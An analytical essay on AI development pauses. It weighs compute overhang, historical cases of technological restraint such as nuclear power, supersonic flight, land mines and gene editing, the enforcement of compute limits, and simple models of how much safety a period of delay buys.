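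AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* argues that governments rarely lift a ban completely, and uses an older example from biology. In 1974 the American National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. The academy could not enforce the halt, but scientists obeyed it. At the Asilomar conference in 1975 they replaced it with guidelines that prohibited some experiments and set conditions for others. Regulators have since relaxed some of those guidelines, but the rules are still stricter than before the halt.

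Restarted reactors are the main exception, because their owners are bringing back the same machines. According to WVPE, Holtec's head, Kris Singh, said Palisades "will be better than a new plant" and would run for another 50 years. That is a bold claim, because the plant first produced power in 1971 and needed repairs to about 1,400 cracked tubes.

### How people used the waiting years

Japan made the best use of its wait. The government wrote stricter safety standards, and companies had to meet them before they could earn money from their reactors again. The reviews also revealed that Chubu Electric had understated the earthquake risk at Hamaoka. Some of the idle time was pure delay, but Japan also gained sea walls, backup systems and better knowledge of the hazards.

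The American supersonic ban lasted much longer and led to less progress. Researchers learned to keep a sonic boom from reaching the ground and to predict where it would land, and NASA built an aircraft designed to soften it. But the FAA still doesn't know how much boom noise people would accept.

Officials were just as slow to settle the noise limits around airports. In 1986 the FAA asked manufacturers how engine design, noise and cost affect one another. In 2008 it announced that future supersonic airliners should meet the same limits as ordinary jets, but it has never made this a general rule. The agency had little reason to finish the work because no airliner was close to certification.

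European regulators spent part of their wait studying gene editing, while other countries gained practical experience with edited crops. European farmers have not grown these crops under observation during that time. Italy made little comparable use of its decades without reactors.

Japan seems to have differed from the others in that its companies had a defined test to pass and a large reward for passing it. The FAA allowed for boomless flight in 1973 but gave designers no numerical target until 2026.

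### Why AI might jump after a pause

Some opponents of an AI pause fear that it would make later progress more dangerous. Companies train AI models on specialised chips. More computing power generally produces a more capable model, and better methods get more out of the same computing power. If a government stopped companies from training stronger models for five years, chips and methods could keep improving. When the pause ended, companies could use five years of improvements at once in their first new models.

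Overhang is progress that builds up unused during a pause and is released quickly afterwards. A sudden release would give researchers little time to study each new level of capability before the next arrived, and society less time to adapt.

A simple calculation shows why people worry. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, and that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every year. After a pause of *T* years, the same budget would go further by a factor of

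2^(*T*/2) × 2^*T*

After five years, the chips contribute a factor of about 5.7 and the methods a factor of 32, for a combined factor of about 181. Without the pause, companies would have made these gains gradually.

The calculation assumes that a company can use all of the accumulated progress at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts this catch-up model with one in which progress resumes at its old pace, so that a two-year pause leaves capabilities permanently two years behind where they would have been. A company that pauses alone loses little if it can catch up, but under the second model it permanently loses two years of its lead.

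The truth probably lies between the two models, because developers learn from each AI system they train. A training run of 10^28 calculations would go better if the company had completed one of 10^27 the year before. Better AI also brings in revenue, investors and researchers, and helps with research. A pause interrupts all of this, so full catch-up is less likely than the calculation implies.

### The search for overhang in other technologies

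If pauses usually lead to sudden jumps, we should find examples in the history of other technologies. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in two collections of historical data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, mostly tracking a technology's cost and the quantity produced. AI Impacts' own study of sudden technological progress adds 21 cases, most of which track record performance. Together they provided several hundred graphs. AI Impacts also looked at technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

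To count as an example of overhang, a graph had to show a clear upward trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, because a technology can also stall when engineers run out of ideas. The later growth had to come from an input that had kept improving during the pause, as chips might during an AI pause.

The land speed record was the closest match. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and large gains resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Speeds rose very quickly for two years after 1963 but did not quite reach the earlier trend, and progress then stalled again.

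Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, but progress paused for reasons internal to the technology. Engineers needed three separate improvements to move from the third generation of cables to the fourth, and had to wait until all three were ready. Particle accelerators advanced in similar bursts, as physicists reached the limits of one design and moved to another.

Alcohol was the main example of a complete ban that a government later reversed. During American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, industrial methods improved and foreign producers kept working, so alcohol might have become much cheaper when legal production resumed. AI Impacts could not find comparable cost figures. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, but this is only weak evidence against a sudden fall in price, because the ban ended during the Great Depression, when many people had less to spend.

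AI Impacts concludes that it knows of no good example of overhang, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. It suggests several reasons:

- Governments often extend temporary bans, or replace them with other restrictions, so the sudden release never comes.
- A ban drives away investors, and talented people choose other careers. Money may return quickly, but rebuilding a skilled workforce takes longer.
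- The input may improve more slowly once it loses a major customer. AI is one of the largest markets for advanced chips, so a pause could reduce the money available to develop them.

The point about skills applies well to nuclear power. It also applies to supersonic flight, since Boom could not find an established company to develop its engine.

AI Impacts also uses nuclear power to show that people do not expect overhang elsewhere. American construction costs fell in the mid-1960s, and if they had kept falling at that rate, new reactors would now cost about a millionth as much as they do. Even optimistic supporters expect looser rules to cut costs by only a factor of ten. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the trend rests on just four years of data, from 1963 to 1966, and there is no reason to expect reactors to become almost free, with or without a pause.

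### How much the search can prove

Very few of the several hundred graphs test the worry about AI. A test needs an outside interruption, an important input that keeps improving during it, and a fairly sudden end. Most technologies in the data never had such an interruption. The land speed record came closest, and it did jump. AI Impacts is right that the jump was short and incomplete, and that few people put serious money into fast cars. Still, two years of very rapid progress is roughly what opponents of a pause fear, even if AI never quite returned to its old trend.

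Bans tend to persist, but this is also a poor reason to dismiss overhang, because nobody learns what would have happened after a ban that never ends. A ban that stays in place prevents any rapid catch-up, and an AI pause with a fixed end date would lack that protection.

One possible counterexample, from outside the original search, is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty and its successors limited the building of large warships until the end of 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The United States had seven large aircraft carriers when it entered the Second World War in December 1941, and it commissioned more than twenty others by 1945. The war would have caused a building boom without any treaty, so it is impossible to tell how much of the surge was overhang from pent-up progress.

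The returning technologies add a little evidence. Restarted reactors restore output that a country used to have, and they have no improving input that could make them suddenly better. The Vogtle reactors in Georgia, built after the long gap in American orders, were late and extremely expensive. Supersonic flight is a better test because computers, materials and ordinary jet engines all improved during the ban. Boom's planned airliner is still slower than Concorde, and nobody has built it yet. This supports AI Impacts' view, although the test is incomplete while the ban is in force.

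Gene-edited crops may provide the best test of overhang. Scientists and seed companies outside Europe have kept improving editing tools and developing new plants, and European breeders will be able to use much of that work from July 2028. If edited crops then spread through Europe much faster than they did elsewhere, that would be evidence of overhang. Breeding and testing local varieties will probably slow their spread.

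### Which kind of pause leaves more overhang

The size of any jump depends heavily on what a pause covers. A government might ban only the training of more capable models, or cap the computing power used to train any one model. It could combine either rule with limits on chips and research.

Under a ceiling on computing power, companies could still use better methods in the models they are allowed to train. Much of the progress in methods would therefore appear during the pause instead of accumulating until the end. This would reduce the overhang, but it also means the pause would not really stop AI from becoming more capable.

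The table applies the invented growth rates used earlier to a five-year pause. "Half speed" means that each doubling takes twice as long.

| Rule for five years | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Possible jump at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more capable models; chips and research continue | 5.7 times | 32 times | 181 times |
| Ceiling on computing power; chips and research continue | 5.7 times | 32 times, used during the pause | 5.7 times |
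| No more capable models; chips and research at half speed | 2.4 times | 5.7 times | 13 times |
| Ceiling on computing power; chips and research at half speed | 2.4 times | 5.7 times, used during the pause | 2.4 times |
| No more capable models; chips and research stop | None | None | None |

Under either rule, letting chips and research continue leaves more overhang than limiting them. The real figures could be higher, because companies might build more data centres during the pause to serve existing customers and switch them to training afterwards. A ceiling could also hold back more progress than the table assumes, since some improved methods work only in very large models, but the companies would have no recent practice in training such models.

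Limits on chips could slow progress in methods as well, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this connection using a measure from the research organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete, judged by the time a human would need. In the model, this length grows in proportion to computing power, so a slowdown in computing power slows all progress. The model assumes that AI cannot improve its own software in a runaway process without more chips. Anyone who expects such a process will expect limits on chips to slow progress less.

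A broader pause is harder to enforce. AI Impacts points out that a government can monitor training runs above 10^26 calculations much more easily than all those above 10^20. Any fixed threshold also becomes harder to police as chips get cheaper and more people can afford to cross it. If enforcement broke down, the pause could end suddenly without anyone planning it.

How an AI pause ends may matter as much as what it covers. A government might repeal it hurriedly after a foreign rival pulled ahead, or a court might strike it down. AI companies could then resume work faster than the owners of restrained technologies usually can. Italy must build reactors before it can use its new law, and European breeders must grow seed, but after a narrow pause AI companies would still have their chips, data centres and most of their staff, and could begin a large training run almost immediately. AI Impacts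 therefore recommends planning for the end from the start, for example by gradually raising the ceiling or replacing it with safety audits of each large training run.

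## How often restraint lasts, and whether AI resembles the lasting cases

Nuclear power, supersonic flight and gene-edited crops attract attention because they are coming back. Anyone who picks cases for that reason will conclude that restraint always ends. If governments had restrained 100 technologies and 80 were still unused today, a writer who studied only the other 20 would count 20 comebacks in 20 cases.

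Technologies that stay abandoned are easier to overlook. Matthijs Maas argues on Verfassungsblog that people remember dangerous new weapons and failed treaties but mostly forget machines that nobody built. People may also wrongly assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could. Maas thinks we therefore underestimate how often restraint succeeds.

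He is probably right about comebacks, but lists of successful restraint have the opposite bias, because researchers compile them by looking for technologies that people gave up. To learn how often restraint lasts, someone would have to list restraints as they begin and follow each one over time. Nobody seems to have done that for technologies.

### Three wider lists

Maas gathered candidate cases from several centuries without a formal rule for choosing them. He gives six causes of long delays, then ten groups of technologies that people planned and then dropped. The dropped technologies include Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, and an early Soviet version of the internet. He also reports that governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

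Some of the delays he describes do not count as restraint. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had seen the opportunity. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas finds that technologies were abandoned because of high costs, political infighting and doubts about feasibility, and he attributes only a few cases to real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion.

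The research group AI Impacts used a stricter definition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of concerns such as ethics or harm to others. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones to study. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases and 11 plausible ones that nobody had yet checked. The investigated cases involve very large sums:

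| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition and accidents |
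| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards get blamed for harm but receive little credit for speed |

These figures measure the value to society, not what one company or government could gain. Geoengineering looks like the strongest case because a large country could benefit by acting alone. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit to a large country at tens of billions or more. But much of that benefit lies decades away, so governments have not yet had to resist a strong temptation. The taboo on researching it has already weakened. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years, according to AI Impacts.

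Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in protests against AI, looked for technologies that had powerful companies or governments behind them and had also attracted protest movements. He studied geoengineering experiments, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He then estimated how many percentage points the protesters had added to the chance of restraint:

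- 10 to 30 points for Germany's nuclear phase-out
- 30 to 50 points for Europe's halt on approving modified crops
- 30 to 60 points for the cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering project that had planned a test flight in Sweden

Harrison spent only two to four hours on each case, so these are informed guesses. He also chose cases in which protest might have worked, so they cannot be used to estimate how often protest works. But they support his narrower conclusion that corporate lobbying and rivalry between states do not always prevent restraint. Germany's phase-out, for example, went against the financial interests of its power companies.

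### Restraint or uselessness?

A technology may stay abandoned because people resisted it or because it was not very useful. The 11 unchecked cases at AI Impacts include nuclear explosives for construction, genetic engineering of humans and land mines. Maas's list includes weather weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft.

| Technology | What stopped it | Position in 2026 | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
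| Nuclear explosives for construction | The United States ended its programme in 1977, the Soviet Union in 1988 | Abandoned | Poor economics |
| Weather weapons | A treaty in force since 1978 | No known programme | Little military value |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | The United States cancelled its bomber in 1961 | Abandoned, though Russia has tested a missile | Better substitutes |
| Edited human embryos | Bans in more than 70 countries | Bans in place, but companies are preparing | Restraint and limited usefulness |
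| Anti-personnel mines | A treaty in force since 1999 | Five European countries have left | Restraint |

In 1957 the American government began Project Plowshare to find civilian uses for nuclear explosions, such as digging harbours and canals. A test in Nevada in 1962 moved about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater nearly 400 metres wide. It also spread radioactive fallout, and a treaty signed the following year banned explosions that sent fallout across national borders. Later tests released natural gas from underground rock, but the gas was slightly radioactive and hard to sell.

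The treaty and public opposition made the work harder, but the programme also had few paying customers. Harrison left the programme out of his main cases because he attributes its end mainly to rising costs, poor commercial prospects and a weaker geopolitical rationale. The explosives did have some use, as Soviet engineers set off more than 100 civilian explosions and sealed burning gas wells with some of them.

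Weather weapons were even less useful. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the monsoon and turn North Vietnamese supply routes to mud. The flights stopped two days after a journalist exposed them. A 1977 United Nations treaty banned hostile changes to the environment with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Public embarrassment seems to have ended the programme, so restraint played a part. But cloud seeding can only add a little rain, and only from suitable clouds, and nobody could show how much the flights had added. Governments gave up a weapon that barely worked, and several still seed clouds to help farmers.

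The United States spent about 15 years and $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber that could fly for days. In the 1950s a converted bomber carried a running reactor on test flights, but it flew on ordinary engines. The crew needed heavy shielding, and a crash could have scattered radioactive material. By the time President Kennedy cancelled the programme, long-range missiles and mid-air refuelling could do most of the same work.

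The United States gave up a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, and Maas counts weapons of this kind among restrained technologies. Russia announced in October 2025 that it had flown one for 14,000 kilometres. The crewed nuclear-powered aircraft has stayed abandoned for more than 60 years, but a related weapon, with no crew to shield from radiation, has returned in a country that saw a use for it.

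Edited human embryos are a more mixed case. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court sent him to prison for three years. The technique therefore exists, and governments have good reason to think others would use it if they could. Its medical value is still limited, because most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing can also cause unintended changes that later generations inherit.

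The pressure comes from people who expect the technique to improve. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised $30 million to study whether it could edit embryos safely. That year, gene-therapy organisations responded to the growing interest by calling for a ten-year international moratorium. The bans remain, but the technology no longer counts as abandoned because there is a funded effort to bring it into use.

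Anti-personnel mines provide the clearest evidence of restraint, because armies had used them for decades and knew they worked. Governments agreed to ban them in 1997 because mines go on killing civilians long after a war ends. More than 160 countries joined the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the mine ban treaty lost members where the military value of mines rose most, among Russia's neighbours. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine had already announced that it was suspending its obligations. About 160 countries remain, but many of them have little reason to expect a land invasion.

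In these five cases, restraint held best where the technology was least useful. The cases were hand-picked, so they suggest a possible pattern but can't reliably show how often restraint lasts. Maas also warns that it is easy to exaggerate a technology's uselessness in hindsight, since engineers might have improved nuclear excavation or cloud seeding if governments had kept funding them. But the cases offer little direct support for restraining a technology that is already useful and becoming more so.

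### What close referendums show

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has tracked what happened to restraints and other policies after they were decided, though he studied laws in general rather than technologies. He collected more than 800 American state policies that had been the subject of close referendums since 1900, and checked whether each was in force decades later. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reproduces the abstract of his paper.

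Popular policies last longer, so a simple comparison of approved and rejected proposals would be misleading. Freitas-Groff reduced this problem by studying votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A proposal that wins 50.5 percent of the vote is probably about as popular as one that wins 49.5 percent, but only the first becomes law. Freitas-Groff therefore attributed the later difference between the two groups to the result of the vote, a method called regression discontinuity.

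After 100 years, just under 80 percent of policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had narrowly failed. The paper estimates that passing a referendum raises the chance of a policy being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Most of the losing proposals that eventually succeeded did so within the first few years or decades.

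Freitas-Groff argues that policies last because people lose interest in them. A referendum draws attention to a subject, but politicians and voters then turn to other issues, and the law stays whether or not they would still choose it. He found no evidence that policies last because they win people over.

Supporters of a defeated proposal sometimes try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used a similar method to study local votes on land conservation. They estimate that every hundred narrow defeats lead to about 50 more referendums and 28 more victories.

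These results count against the idea that governments will soon undo any ban that becomes inconvenient. The American supersonic ban fits the explanation well, since few voters thought about it during the 53 years it stayed in force. But bans on valuable technologies differ from most state laws in ways that probably make them less durable:

- **Continuing attention.** Policies last less well when they attract more interest after the vote. AI companies and their customers would have strong reasons to keep a ban in the news.
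- **Weaker versions.** Where lawmakers can adjust the terms, as with taxes and federal legislation, Freitas-Groff found signs that defeated proposals return in a weaker form. A ban can likewise stay on the books while exceptions make it less important.
- **Other countries.** A state law can last while the technology develops elsewhere. Freitas-Groff measured whether the policy was in force and did not ask whether it achieved its purpose.

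A failed vote may also do little to settle an issue that remains urgent. Taiwan's referendum on restarting the Maanshan nuclear plant failed, but within months the government was preparing to restart it.

### What makes AI harder to restrain

AI lacks several features that Maas associates with past restraint. Companies can sell AI products without a long period of development, no single institution controls the technology, and public hostility is not strong enough to stop it. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay about long pauses similarly argues that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and might recover its costs a few years later, much sooner than the owner of a new nuclear reactor could.

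Military value also makes restraint harder to sustain, because a government that thinks AI could decide a war will be reluctant to stop while a rival continues. Russia's neighbours similarly stopped trusting a mine ban that Russia had never joined.

Restraining a technology as valuable as AI has few precedents. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that few technologies, if any, have ever had the potential to multiply economic output by ten. Its closest historical comparison is England's attempt to keep its industrial machinery from foreign competitors. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers took machines, blueprints and skilled workers abroad despite the bans, which Parliament eventually repealed as futile. The paper concludes that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, but that there is no compelling reason to expect a delay of several decades.

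The machinery bans lasted about 60 years but failed during that time, and the failure is more relevant to AI than how long they lasted. AI is even easier to copy than a loom. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and the weights of the leading openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett points out that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a small cluster to run it. (Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is not the Matthew Barnett who co-wrote the Mechanize essay.) A company could promise to delete a dangerous model, but nobody knows how to prove that it has kept no copies.

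AI also becomes cheaper to build at a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a developer needs *N* chips to train a particular model today, and this requirement falls by a factor of *g* every year. If the chips and the length of training stay the same, one chip would be enough after

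*T* = ln *N* / ln *g* years

A training run that needs 100,000 chips would need only one after about 10.5 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and after less than three years if it falls sixtyfold. This calculation is crude, because one chip has too little memory to train a large model in the usual way and methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause, though better chips would shorten the time. Still, a limit on large training runs would gradually become less effective unless governments also restricted research. By contrast, 50 years of progress has not made it possible for an individual to build a nuclear power plant at home.

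Partial restraint may also be less useful with AI. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts observes that the danger from most technologies grows with the amount people build, so halving the number of reactors roughly halves the waste. A single sufficiently dangerous AI system, however, might threaten the whole world. If so, a restraint as incomplete as the ban on land mines would not be enough.

### What makes AI easier to restrain

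The most advanced AI still depends on equipment that is hard to make and hard to hide. A few factories make almost all high-end AI chips, and they rely on a few suppliers for specialised memory and for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which would be much easier for a government to find than a secret laboratory for editing embryos.

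Peter Barnett proposes using this concentration to limit AI training. Governments would track new chips, gather large clusters into monitored data centres and forbid training above a set amount of computing power. They would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. People could keep using existing AI systems, so they would lose less under the policy. Fairly few researchers can advance the most capable systems, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret programme might also attract attention.

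*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the most advanced AI is mostly developed in the United States, which would make a short American pause more effective. A lasting pause would also need China. Peter Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties as a precedent, because Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He doubts that today's leaders would accept similar inspections for AI unless they thought the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

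The equipment is becoming less concentrated in some ways. Smugglers and ordinary buyers are spreading chips to more places, and researchers are learning to train models across several sites. A secret programme would need only enough untracked chips for one large training run, even if most of the world's supply stayed under supervision. Barnett thinks governments could still track new chips fairly easily but may find it very hard to recover chips that have already spread.

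Governments also have a selfish reason to restrain AI if they believe the warnings. A country that loses control of an advanced AI system could be among its first victims, whereas giving up land mines mainly protects civilians wherever a country's army might have fought. CFCs are an encouraging comparison because phasing them out also served a country's own interests. According to figures Harrison cites, the treaty that phased them out would have brought the United States about $3.5 trillion in benefits from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country had taken part.

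The comparison between AI and the ozone treaty depends on officials accepting the evidence of danger. Scientists found the ozone hole in 1985, two years before governments agreed to the treaty, and chemical companies could expect to profit from substitutes. No comparable discovery has settled the dispute about AI's dangers, and AI developers have no obvious substitute to sell.

### Heninger's case for a long pause

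Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote AI Impacts' three case studies, thinks existing institutions could hold back AI for a long time. His example is nuclear power in the United States, where regulators made reactors too expensive while the rest of the economy continued to grow. In an essay for the organization, he imagines telling someone in 1978 that the country would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. That person might expect the cause to be a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state.

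Heninger argues that innovation is harder to relocate than it looks, so he doubts critics' fear that research would simply move abroad. In most industries, advances come from a few cities where skilled people, investors and suppliers have gathered over many years. If regulation breaks up such a cluster, another country may not be able to recreate it. Two of China's newest reactor types still build on American and German experiments from the 1960s. He also thinks it is easier to prevent an invention than to stop its spread, because imitators know the invention works and can copy its design.

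Most of Heninger's precedents lasted about 50 years. He considers them useful evidence about a pause of up to a century, but much weaker evidence about a thousand-year pause. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay on the inevitability of AI, argued in 2023 that gradually tightening regulation might hold back AI research for 50 years. He thought a much longer pause would require something more drastic.

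People often reply that these pauses lasted because the technologies were unprofitable. Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that nuclear power never got much cheaper, whereas solar panels and batteries fell in price as companies made more of them. But AI Impacts' *Nuclear power* notes that the financial costs of nuclear power are highly disputed.

The economic reply is largely right about nuclear explosives and aircraft, and partly right about American reactors, since orders collapsed when demand for electricity slowed. But restraint can also raise costs, and if it lasts long enough, it can make a technology look like a commercial failure. Korzekwa notes that early reactors became cheaper as the industry built more of them. From about 1970, tighter rules and public opposition reduced construction and left companies with fewer chances to learn.

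AI developers are less exposed to this effect because they already have customers and years of experience. A pause would stop some of their learning but would not return AI to the position of an unproven reactor design. Commenters on the AI Impacts essay also object that Heninger lists successful bans and omits failed ones, especially bans on things that people can make cheaply and in secret. The most advanced AI systems can't yet be made that way, but cheaper training could make it easier.

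In 2023 Heninger told a critic that he doubted governments saw AI as an overwhelming prize. He counted words in a British strategy document, which mentioned AI 15 times, "cyber" 45 times and "nuclear" 43 times. The count was a reasonable indication of official priorities then, but it is a poor guide to priorities in 2026, when Japan and Taiwan are bringing back nuclear reactors partly to supply the AI industry with electricity.

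Heninger's strongest point is that talent and money would leave AI during a long pause, so training methods would improve much more slowly. The slowdown would have to be severe. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. To keep it out of reach of a single chip for 50 years, the computing power needed to train it could fall by a factor of no more than about 1.26 a year. Recent estimates of that yearly factor range from 3 to 60. Restrictions on research might slow progress that much for a while, but no government has tried to enforce them on work that people can do with ordinary computers.

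A pause of several years therefore looks much more plausible than one of 50 years, if the United States and China both take part while the chips are still easy to find. The historical cases do not rule out a longer pause, but most of the restraints that lasted half a century were on technologies that were less profitable, harder to copy or much less useful in war.

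## What delay alone is worth for AI safety

Even if the United States and China could delay advanced AI for a few years, they would have to decide whether the delay was worthwhile. Waiting does not by itself make a technology safer, as the long American supersonic ban showed.

### What time can buy, and what it costs

Alignment researchers could use the time to look for ways to detect unintended aims in AI systems before anyone relies on them. Governments could work out how to verify an agreement, since neither the United States nor China is likely to stop training large models without some way to check the other's data centres. Companies could repair software flaws before AI that can exploit them becomes common. Everyone would also have longer to learn how serious the danger is, and what they learn might justify extending the pause or ending it early.

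A short pause helps far more with quick safety work than with slow work. A company can fix its own security holes in weeks, but a treaty with inspections takes years to negotiate.

The most obvious drawback of delay is that the benefits of AI arrive later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year. He expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure the diseases that kill most of them. Nobody knows how soon cures would follow, so 62 million is closer to an upper limit on the lives lost per year of delay than an estimate.

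The world also stays exposed to wars, pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might have helped prevent. And if only the most careful developer stops, it may lose its lead to a rival that takes fewer precautions. The resulting system could then be more dangerous than if nobody had paused.

### A simple model

Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers build superintelligence without any delay. Suppose that safety work lowers this chance by the same proportion every year. After an effective delay of *T* years, it is

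risk = *p* × e^(−*kT*)

The number *k* measures how fast safety work lowers the risk. The risk falls by about 22 percent a year if *k* is 0.25 and by about 2 percent if *k* is 0.02. The effective delay is how much later superintelligence arrives because of the pause, and it can be shorter than the pause itself.

Each year of delay also adds *b* percentage points of risk from other sources. The net gain is therefore

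gain = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kT*)) − *b* × *T*

The table uses a starting risk of 20 percent, other risks of 0.5 percentage points a year and an effective delay of two years. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

| *k* | Risk after two years | Reduction | Cost in other risks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 19.2% | 0.8 points | 1 point | −0.2 points |
| 0.05 | 18.1% | 1.9 points | 1 point | 0.9 points |
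| 0.10 | 16.4% | 3.6 points | 1 point | 2.6 points |
| 0.25 | 12.1% | 7.9 points | 1 point | 6.9 points |
| 0.50 | 7.4% | 12.6 points | 1 point | 11.6 points |

At first, a delay lowers the risk by *p* × *k* points a year but loses *b* points a year. It is worth starting only if *k* is greater than *b*/*p*, which is 0.025 here. Safety work therefore has to make some progress, but it doesn't need to be very fast.

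The gains shrink as the risk falls. The delay should end when another year would cost as much as it gained, which happens at

*T* = ln(*pk*/*b*) / *k*

With *k* = 0.25, the best delay is about nine years, and the remaining risk is 2 percent. With *k* = 0.02, the best delay is zero.

If AI companies catch up quickly after a pause, the effective delay gets shorter. If they recover half of the two years, *T* is 1, and with *k* = 0.25 the reduction in risk falls from 7.9 points to 4.4. The downside of the pause also halves, to 0.5 points, so the pause is still worthwhile, though much less so.

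Losing a careful developer's lead could do more damage. With *k* = 0.25, two years of safety work multiply the risk by about 0.61. If a less careful company takes the lead and the starting risk rises from 20 to 33 percent, two years of work only bring it back to 20 percent. With the extra percentage point of other risks, a rise to about 31 percent is enough to cancel the benefit.

### What the formula leaves out

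The formula treats *p* and *k* as separate, but both depend on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, the risk is low and research lowers it quickly. If it is hard, the risk is high and research barely helps. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely:

| | Starting risk | *k* | Reduction over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 5% | 0.5 | 3.2 points |
| Alignment is hard | 35% | 0.02 | 1.4 points |
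| Average of the two outcomes | 20% | | 2.3 points |
| Formula applied to the average *p* and *k* | 20% | 0.26 | 8.1 points |

Putting the averages into the formula makes the pause look more than three times as valuable as it is. Its true value is still slightly more than the 1-point loss. Anyone who claims that the danger is very large and that a short pause would remove most of it needs to explain why a hard problem would be mostly solved so quickly.

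In reality *k* would also change over time, since researchers usually solve the easiest problems first, and *b* might rise if people found new harmful uses for existing AI. The formula covers only the risk of catastrophe, so it leaves out the cures and economic growth that people forgo while they wait. The main disagreement in the published work is over how much weight those benefits deserve.

### People alive today and people not yet born

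In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom counted future people as much as present ones and assumed that humanity could eventually settle other galaxies. Under these assumptions, any delay prevents an enormous number of possible lives. But the resources of those galaxies would last for billions of years, so a 10-million-year delay would waste less than 1 percent of that time. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

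His 2026 paper counts only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

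(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety work lowers the risk. The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these best delays:

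| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

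The longest delays are justified when risk is high and research progresses fairly slowly. If progress is very fast, researchers soon finish the useful work, and if there is none, waiting achieves nothing.

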